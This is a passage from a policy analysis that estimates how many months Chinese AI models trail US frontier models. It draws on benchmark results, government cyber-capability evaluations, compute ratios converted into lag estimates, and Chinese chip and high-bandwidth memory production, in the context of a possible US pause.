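All five models score above 90 on the first two tests, which on their own would suggest that the lead had gone, but PortBench separates them by almost 40 points. PortBench is harder as well as private, and a harder test spreads scores out even if nobody has trained a model for a particular test. Comparing odds of success instead of percentages removes most of that effect. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and five times on PortBench, as one would expect if GLM-5.2's public score overstated its ability. However, Opus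 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so GLM-5.2 is no further behind Opus 4.8 on the private one.

American companies train for public benchmarks too. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench. Targeted training therefore makes a Chinese model look closer only to the extent that Chinese companies do more of it, and one private test of one skill can't measure how much more they do. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks changed the figure more clearly, cutting its apparent lag from eight months to two.

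CAISI's estimated lag for GLM-5.2 was also shorter than for V4 Pro. It judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### Cyber tasks

Governments have tested Chinese models most closely on cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its figures of four to seven months on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they cover only cyber ability. AISI warns against extending them to other abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

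The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, five months older. The second was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

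AISI puts less weight on the network attack because it has fewer such tests. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it did not tune anything to get the best from them. CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which makes the four-month figure more credible.

Both comparisons use US models from before April 2026. In that month Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The four-month look-back lag in June therefore does not show how long Chinese models will take to match those two. The first indication came in July, when the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the next Chinese flagship, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

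Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious result is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it in an average of 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

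UK AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months. They had run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and its overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates given as a length of time, from shortest to longest. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's estimates of six and four months are the time between the release dates of the models it judged similar.

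| Source | Chinese model | Test or basis | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, old edition | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | DeepSeek V4 Pro | benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | May 2026 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's own technical paper | spring 2026 | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber tests | July 2026 | about 4 |
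| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 70 cyber tasks; simulated network attack | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | nine benchmarks in four fields | July 2026 | about 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine benchmarks in five fields | May 2026 | about 8 |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models in general | projection, no test | November 2026 | up to 9 |

The nine months in the last row is a forecast. Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and argued that tighter limits on rented chips and better defences against distillation could stretch the gap to nine. It gave no method for calculating the increase. The article also cites an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, which is better evidence of the gap in autumn 2026.

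The measured lags are shortest when the company picked the tests or the index favours short practical tasks. Broad sets of tests, fixed in advance, show a lag of six to eight months. Longer tasks, such as AISI's simulated network, also seem to give longer lags, though this is based on few tests so far. The broad figures are the relevant ones for a pause, because a pause would stop progress on every ability at once.

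### Models that US companies keep in-house

All the measured lags in the table count from public releases, or close to it. If US companies hold a finished model for longer than Chinese companies do, release dates make the lead look smaller than it is. The correction is simple:

true lag = measured lag + US holding time − Chinese holding time

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a model held back from the public. Anthropic's employees had a model of that name from 24 February 2026, according to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but restricted access. The public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. scaling01 converted Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's own index to an ECI of about 161, compared with 160 for Fable 5 at the time. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled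 from Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Fable 5 on 23 October, with a reported score of 162. The size of China's lag depends on which American date one counts from.

| Date for the US model | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro in months |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 goes on public release, 9 June | 4.5 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 6.5 |
| Anthropic's employees have Mythos Preview, 24 February | 7.9 |

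The last row is the least certain. scaling01 points out that the February version may not have been the one Anthropic described in April. Treating Kimi K3.1 Pro as a match also makes all three lags slightly too short, because it scored half a point below Fable 5 in the September data and Mythos Preview was probably a little stronger than Fable 5.

ChinaTalk's article proposes, as a personal estimate, adding two months to the US lead for models held in-house. Two months also passed between Mythos Preview's announcement and Fable 5's release, but Mythos Preview was an unusual model whose cyber ability had prompted international warnings. The evidence from GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 is weaker. In July scaling01 presumed that both had finished training, and they came out at the start of September. If scaling01 was right, the companies held them for at least six or seven weeks. scaling01 would allow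 about a month for US companies' more thorough safety testing.

Adding two months for unreleased models raises Epoch's average gap from seven months to nine, and CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro from eight to ten. The extra months matter for a pause because US companies already have these models and would keep them when they stopped. On the trend line, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4.4 months behind the public frontier when it was released, so it would have been about six and a half months behind the frontier that includes unreleased models.

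The two-month figure is right only if Chinese companies hold back almost nothing, and the evidence on that is thin. ChinaTalk cites signs that they tend to rush models out. Consistent with this, Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of the launch and Kimi K3.1 Pro's within 12. Competition also gives a company with the best model good reason to put it on sale. Bloomberg Intelligence described the market Chinese companies sell into as having more than 1,100 language models and a price war.

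Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether Chinese companies hold back finished models than whether American ones do. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with its system-level safeguards switched off while the public could not use it, but for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro it downloaded the published weights. Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had pushed back its release calendar because it had less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A delay of that kind would mean that the model was finished late, not that the company held it back once it was finished. If Chinese companies did hold finished models for a month on average, the correction would shrink from two months to one.

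### What insiders guess

People who run AI companies have seen unreleased models, at least their own, and officials sometimes have too, but their public guesses are opinions without a stated test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be a matter of months behind. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, put the lag at three months in some core technologies in March 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, put it at three to six months that June. Lee sells Chinese models, and Sacks was arguing for looser limits on sales of American chips abroad. Elon Musk forecast in January 2026 that China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute, but his forecast is about future chips and electricity and doesn't estimate the current lag.

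In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, gave a better-founded estimate that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A few weeks later, AISI's published tests gave an estimate of four to seven months.

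## How a compute advantage converts into months of lead

Analysts can also estimate the lead by taking the ratio of American to Chinese compute and working out how long China would need to grow its compute by that factor. This gives the lag to expect without drafting. The estimate depends on whose compute is counted, and the ratios published in late 2026 range from 3.5:1 to 16:1.

### Whose compute the ratios compare

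The United States as a whole has about nine times China's AI compute, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026). Earlier estimates range from five to ten times. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, or five to one. A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives 77 and 12 per cent, or 6.4 to 1, though the same commentary also puts the American advantage at roughly ten times.

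Every national compute ratio depends on an uncertain estimate of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) had two analysts estimate it separately. One added up every chip China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented, and the other worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk was confident of that number only to within a factor of ten. The unit also ignores memory and software, where Chinese chips are weaker, so it probably overstates China's effective compute.

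The compute ratio also depends on whether rented chips count as Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they made up about a fifth of China's compute in November. Excluding them would raise a ratio of 9 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American AI companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. This estimate includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole. That doesn't fit the other national figures and is probably a loose retelling of the company estimate.

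Parrack also compares one leading American company with one Chinese counterpart and puts the ratio at about 3.5 to 1.

Spending gives a rough check on these numbers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Goldman Sachs projected that in 2026 five American technology giants would invest about $764 billion and four Chinese ones about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1 (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026, a financial news site's summary). The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which would make the ratio about 12 to 1 in chips.

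| Ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | one leading US company and one Chinese company | Parrack, October 2026 |
| 5 to 1 | advanced AI chips in each country in 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| 6.4 to 1 | total compute in each country | RAND, spring 2025 |
| 7.5 to 1 | 2026 investment by the technology giants, in dollars | Goldman Sachs, in Heffernan |
| 9 to 1 | total compute in each country | Parrack, October 2026 |
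| over 10 to 1 | 2025 compute spending, Anthropic against MiniMax and Z.ai combined | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| 16 to 1 | the top US AI companies and the Chinese ones | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk, December 2026 |

Parrack's two ratios are compatible if compute is more concentrated in China than in the US. Nine divided by 3.5 is about 2.6, so an American company with a tenth of US compute would compete with a Chinese company that has about a quarter of China's.

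The ratios of 16 and 3.5 are harder to reconcile. Suppose five American companies of equal size share 16 units of compute and all the Chinese AI companies share one. Each American company then has 3.2 times as much compute as all the Chinese companies combined, so it could have only 3.5 times as much as a single Chinese company if that company held nearly all the Chinese compute. If the 16 instead compares a typical American company with a typical Chinese one, it contradicts the 3.5.

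The most likely explanation is that the two estimates refer to different Chinese companies. ByteDance and Alibaba can afford many more chips than Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The three smaller companies made most of the models that first matched American ones on the ECI, so a ratio towards the high end better describes the companies that set the measured lag.

### From a ratio to months

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, and that effective compute grows by the same factor g every year in both countries. Suppose also that American companies have R times as much of it as Chinese companies on any given day. The Chinese companies reach today's American level once they have grown by a factor of R. After L years they have grown by g multiplied by itself L times, so g^L = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

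L = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

The growth factor g is the yearly growth in computing capacity multiplied by the yearly improvement in algorithms. The world's AI computing capacity rose a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or about fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). A common estimate for algorithms is threefold a year, which makes g about 15.

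For a ratio of 16 to 1, the lag is ln(16)/ln(15) = 2.77/2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives about 10 months, and 3.5 to 1 gives about six.

The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so it varies less than the wide range of ratios suggests. Each doubling of the ratio adds about three months, so if ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute were wrong by a factor of two, the implied lag would change by only about three months.

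Equal growth is a strong assumption. If effective compute in China grew eightfold a year instead of 15-fold, a Chinese company starting with a sixteenth of the American amount would need 16 months rather than 12 to reach the present American level. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would also grow every year.

The formula also assumes that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time. If Chinese companies instead had to retrace every American step, they would get each improvement in algorithms with the same delay as the chips. The algorithm term would then cancel out, and the lag would be ln(R) ÷ ln(5) years, or 21 months for a ratio of 16 to 1. ChinaTalk uses a measure of this kind, months of compute delay, to judge the new American rule on rented chips. The measure is how much later Chinese compute reaches a given level, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between models to be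 narrower.

Where the lag falls between 12 and 21 months therefore depends on how fast methods leak. The AI Futures Project thinks they leak quickly, through published papers, researchers who change employers and rivals using each other's models. But a company short of chips may also find fewer improvements of its own. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. That assumption would fail if AI systems began to improve AI software quickly without needing more chips.

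### Other rates of algorithmic progress

The threefold estimate for algorithms may be far too low for companies that are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the California research institute MIRI, tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each level of capability over time. It estimates that the compute needed to match a level already reached falls by a factor of about 60 a year, or halves every two months.

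In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one reader thought a 60-fold gain was too high and a threefold gain too low, but found the 16-fold to 26-fold gains at some capability levels reasonable, or slightly high. The table applies these rates to the three main ratios, with chips growing fivefold a year throughout.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Lag at 16 to 1, in months | Lag at 9 to 1 | Lag at 3.5 to 1 |
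|---|---|---|---|
| none, or arriving as late as the chips | 20.7 | 16.4 | 9.3 |
| 3 times | 12.3 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| 16 times | 7.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 26 times | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 60 times | 5.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The lower rates are the better guide to how far behind China would be without drafting. The higher rates describe how little compute a company needs to reach a level that another has already reached, and a follower can reduce that compute by training on the leader's outputs. They therefore shorten the lag partly by including the effect of drafting, which the lag is meant to leave out. MIRI's estimate also relies on the Artificial Analysis index, on which Chinese models looked closer to the frontier than on the ECI.

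Even those estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing the usual assumptions could change some of them by close to a factor of ten. It also says that much of the measured gain may come from a few techniques that work better the more compute a company uses. Such techniques would help American companies more than Chinese ones, so the lag would be longer than the formula gives.

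### The Institute for Progress's 13 months

The Institute for Progress starts from the 16 to 1 ratio but does not assume growth rates for chips and algorithms. According to ChinaTalk, it used how capabilities have risen with compute in the past to conclude that the ratio alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Heffernan says it measured capabilities with the ECI. If so, a 13-month lead is about 15 points at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, or nearly four points for each of the four doublings in a sixteenfold compute advantage.

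In the formula, a 13-month lead corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year instead of 15-fold. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because both methods start with the same ratio. With Parrack's 3.5 to 1, the Institute's method would have given about six months.

A detail from 80,000 Hours shows that the Institute's conversion is also logarithmic. It estimates that distillation gives Chinese companies back about half of the 13 months, which is like giving them four times as many chips. That would cut the ratio from 16 to 4, and ln(4) is half of ln(16).

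*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the science and policy blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a longer estimate, equating ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. For that ratio, the formula gives ten months if algorithms are shared and 17 months if they are not, so the lower half of the range is plausible. A two-year lead would require effective compute to grow only about threefold a year, which is slower than the growth from chips alone has been.

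The measured lag is shorter than the 16 to 1 ratio implies. Epoch AI finds an average of seven months, or nine with the two-month allowance for unreleased models. If 16 to 1 is the right ratio, Chinese companies gain four to six months from something other than their own chips. If the right ratio is 3.5 to 1, the formula gives about six months, so chips explain most of the lag and drafting helps Chinese companies little. A pause would be worse for the United States in the second case, because Chinese companies that depended little on American ones would lose little when the Americans stopped.

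### From compute to research speed

Parrack converts a compute advantage into research speed instead of months of lead. He estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. More compute lets researchers run more experiments at once, but speed rises less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

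The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so the estimate implies that research speed rises roughly as the square root of compute. Parrack does not apply this rule to the other ratios, but it would make a company with nine times the compute three times as fast and one with 16 times the compute four times as fast.

Parrack concludes from the estimate that an American company could match its Chinese rival's research speed with under a third of its own compute. It could instead put twice the rival's compute into research, work about 1.4 times as fast and still have over 40 per cent of its chips left for safety and security work.

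Taken at face value, a speed ratio of 1.9 means that in a year the American company would make 12 months of progress and the Chinese company a little over six, so the lag would grow by nearly six months a year. The measured lag has not grown that way since 2024. Drafting may have made up the difference in speed, or the speed ratio may hold only when the two companies are equally advanced. A company that is behind still has easier improvements left to make, so it may advance as fast as the leader even with fewer chips. The lag would then settle at a steady length, as it does in the formula.

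China graduates about twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, but the AI Futures Project argues that even an advantage of two to four times in talent would do little to make up for having fewer chips. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best now working, would make progress only 25 times faster because they would have to share the same compute.

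The argument is weaker than it sounds, because if the same rule held for smaller numbers, four times the talent would speed up research about 1.9 times, as much as Parrack expects from 3.5 times the compute. The AI Futures Project has better grounds for doubting that China has such an advantage at all, since American companies recruit worldwide.

### Whether Chinese companies use their chips better

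A Chinese company could also offset its shortage by getting more from each chip. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computation of o1, the OpenAI model it came close to matching, although their figure for o1 was a guess. But efficiency gains shorten the lag only if Western companies don't make the same gains. If both sides double their efficiency, a 16-to-1 compute advantage stays 16 to 1.

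Epoch AI examined three ways in which companies with little compute might gain more than rivals with more of it: inventing better methods, copying them, and training on rivals' outputs.

Testing whether a new method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and American companies have more of it than Chinese companies do. They also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scarce compute does push Chinese companies to invent. DeepSeek developed methods that saved a great deal of compute, and a company with smaller training runs can risk more on an untried method. But OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model and reasoning models, which mattered more than any single saving. ChinaTalk adds that American companies can adopt Chinese inventions too, especially since Chinese companies publish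 so much.

Copying an AI system is quick but still takes months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a company that knew exactly how a new American model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and American companies would keep advancing meanwhile.

Training on rivals' outputs does the most to offset a compute disadvantage, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several. That gain depends on having a leader to learn from, so it would shrink in a pause.

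The best-known evidence for Chinese efficiency was the reported $6 million cost of training DeepSeek's model. The AI Futures Project cites later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, because DeepSeek had bought many chips before the export controls took effect. The two figures probably cover different things. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so the price of one run is a poor measure of what a model costs to develop. Z.ai's chip-related delays, reported by Tom's Hardware, also suggest that better methods have not ended Chinese companies' dependence on the chip supply.

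### Research and serving users

Compute used to answer users' questions does not improve the next model, so the lead depends on the ratio of research compute. Suppose American companies have 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies but use half of it to serve users, while Chinese companies use only a fifth of theirs. The research ratio is then 10 to 1, and the formula gives a lag of 10 months instead of 12.

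It isn't clear that Chinese companies use a smaller share of their compute to serve users. RAND assumed that both countries divide their compute in similar ways. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. If ByteDance has far less than half of OpenAI's compute, serving users takes up a larger share of its compute than of OpenAI's. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can avoid some of this computing because they publish their models' weights, which lets other companies run the models on their own chips.

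RAND used the split to explain how a country with a tenth of the compute can still build strong models. China could put enough chips into one important training run and have too few for everything else. RAND took the argument too far when it forecast that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, because on the ECI they did not. The argument leaves out the experiments that come before the main run, which use most of a company's research compute.

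China's compute shortage would affect deployment most. Parrack supposes that China puts half its compute into research and that one American company matches that amount. If the United States had 9 times as much compute as China overall, it would then have 17 times as much left for running AI in the economy and the military. If five American companies each matched the Chinese research effort, that ratio would fall to 13 to 1.

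### One Chinese project against several American companies

The formula applies to whichever project builds the best model, so a country can shorten its lag by merging its projects. Such a merger is the central concern of *Why America Wins*. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute, while Google had about 15 per cent and OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent. In its scenario, China pools 10 per cent of the world's chips in a single national project, while the American companies stay separate and the largest has 15 to 20 per cent.

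The ratio between the two leaders is then 1.5 or 2 to 1, although the national ratio is still 5 to 1. The formula gives a lag of two to three months, while the AI Futures Project forecast three to six. With Parrack's newer national ratio of 9 to 1, the same degree of pooling against an American company with a fifth of US compute gives a ratio of 2.7 to 1 between the leaders and a lag of a little over four months.

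Pooling compute in one project would help China more than any plausible gain in efficiency. A project that went from 1 per cent of the world's compute to 10 per cent would gain the equivalent of ten months of progress, more than the whole measured lag. This gain would come only once, and after the merger the lag would again depend on how fast each side's compute grew. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reports that each American technology giant has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. If so, Chinese companies would still be short of chips after pooling, though the comparison overstates what any one American AI project has, because the giants rent out much of their compute.

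The AI Futures Project expected China to begin pooling its compute in 2026 and to nearly finish by 2027. In autumn 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were still releasing rival models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argued in April that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American company, which is difficult while they compete so hard.

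The chips would also be awkward to combine. RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, along with more electricity and harder engineering. ChinaTalk estimated in November that about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models is in rented data centres abroad. Moving data between sites can be slow. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, 80,000 Hours reports. A national project could run separate experiments at each site, but it would have trouble using all the sites for one training run.

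American companies could pool their compute too. A single American project with the same share of national compute as the Chinese one would restore the 9 to 1 ratio and a lag of about ten months. The AI Futures Project assumed there would be little pooling of this kind. In a one-sided pause, China could spend months merging its companies and moving staff and chips without falling further behind.

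## How many AI chips China could make or obtain during a pause

During a pause, Chinese companies would keep the chips they already had and could get more only from China's own factories or by buying, smuggling or renting American chips. The factories supply relatively few. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend processors in 2026, with the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents that year, 26 times as many.

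US companies buy most of Nvidia's output. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they buy the same share of Nvidia's 2026 chips, they will receive about 16 million H100-equivalents, nearly 19 times Huawei's total. This estimate excludes the chips Google and Amazon design themselves.

### Wafers and working chips

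A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Huawei's Ascend processor combines two large dies with memory. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints dies for Huawei with a 7-nanometre-class process. A smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that prints Nvidia's chips, uses a 3-nanometre process for Nvidia's newest processor, Rubin, and already has a 2-nanometre process.

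Outsiders disagree about how many such wafers China can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts output for SMIC alone, and the consultancy calls its forecast conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper Nikkei, whose unnamed sources described a national target. Shilov's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* says the bank UBS based its estimate on conversations with people in the industry.

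| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Nikkei, in TrendForce | all of China, 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm | no figure | under 20,000 in February | target of 100,000 within one to two years |
| UBS, in Shilov | all of China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 | no total given | target of 150,000 to 160,000 by year-end |

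All figures are wafers per month. The UBS row includes older processes, so the 7-nanometre part is smaller. SMIC's rival Hua Hong has also started 7-nanometre production, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) gives a forecast of only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Many dies on each wafer don't work. The share that do, known as the yield, falls sharply as dies get larger. SMIC does not publish its yields, but if defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 12 per cent for 800 mm² dies, 18 per cent for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent for the roughly 400 mm² dies in the newer Ascend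 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to raise the yield.

These yields can be used to check whether SMIC has enough wafers. A standard wafer holds about 140 of the smaller dies used in the Ascend 950, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 processors. It holds about 80 of the larger dies used in the 910C, with enough working ones for seven processors. Epoch's 2026 figure of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs would therefore take about 9,000 wafers a month, or 11,000 if a fifth of the processors failed in assembly. Even the higher number is only a little over half of Nikkei's low figure.

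Huawei shares SMIC's manufacturing capacity with other Chinese chip designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate limit than the designers' skill. Cambricon, for example, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but SMIC would have to take wafers from other important customers to supply it (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). SMIC's factories, including those for older chips, ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). A wafer shortage probably hurts the smaller designers more than Huawei, because Beijing treats Huawei as its national champion.

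SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If a pause began on 1 January 2027, the first Ascends from wafers that SMIC started that day would be ready in September. A six-month pause would therefore end before any extra wafers started in response to it became finished chips.

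### High-bandwidth memory

AI processors need very fast memory beside them because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. Since December 2024, US rules have barred the three main producers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling it to China. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks before the ban, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

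The table shows how much Huawei's 2026 output depends on it. The unit figures are Epoch's medians. The last column divides Epoch's total, assuming an Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-stacked memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
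| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43 per cent of the compute in Huawei's 2026 chips comes from processors with foreign memory. Another 43 per cent comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts, a task that needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers. Only the remaining seventh comes from chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

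Chinese companies are trying to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's largest memory maker, CXMT, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. To estimate how many processors this memory could supply, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent by 2028, and that each wafer would take five months to reach a finished chip. It also added a small amount from another Chinese maker, XMC. On these assumptions, if Huawei used only this memory, its output would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Measured by memory speed instead of computing speed, it would reach 3.2 per cent.

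Even Epoch's forecast of 240,000 processors using Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's latest version was reportedly in risk production, an early run before the manufacturing process is fully qualified. Huawei sells processors with HBM of its own design but does not name the maker.

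Epoch published no total for Huawei's 2027 output. If Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM grows at a steady rate between Epoch's 2026 and 2028 estimates, it will be about 0.4 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Another 0.4 million from chips with slower memory would bring Huawei's total to 0.8 million, slightly less than in 2026. Huawei's output would therefore be roughly flat during a 2027 pause, unless it found a new foreign source of memory.

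### Processors and clusters

Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand for its AI chips, as its own Eric Xu has admitted, according to a Register report relayed in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The Ascend 910C had sold out by August, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. Huawei's plans had looked smaller a year earlier, when RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for about 800,000 two-die processors. Epoch's median estimate is nearly twice that.

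Huawei compensates for weak processors by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's standard rack. A system of 8,192 was due in the last quarter of 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later. The chip counts make Huawei's large systems look better than they are, because only neighbouring chips in them can exchange data at full speed, whereas all 72 in Nvidia's rack can.

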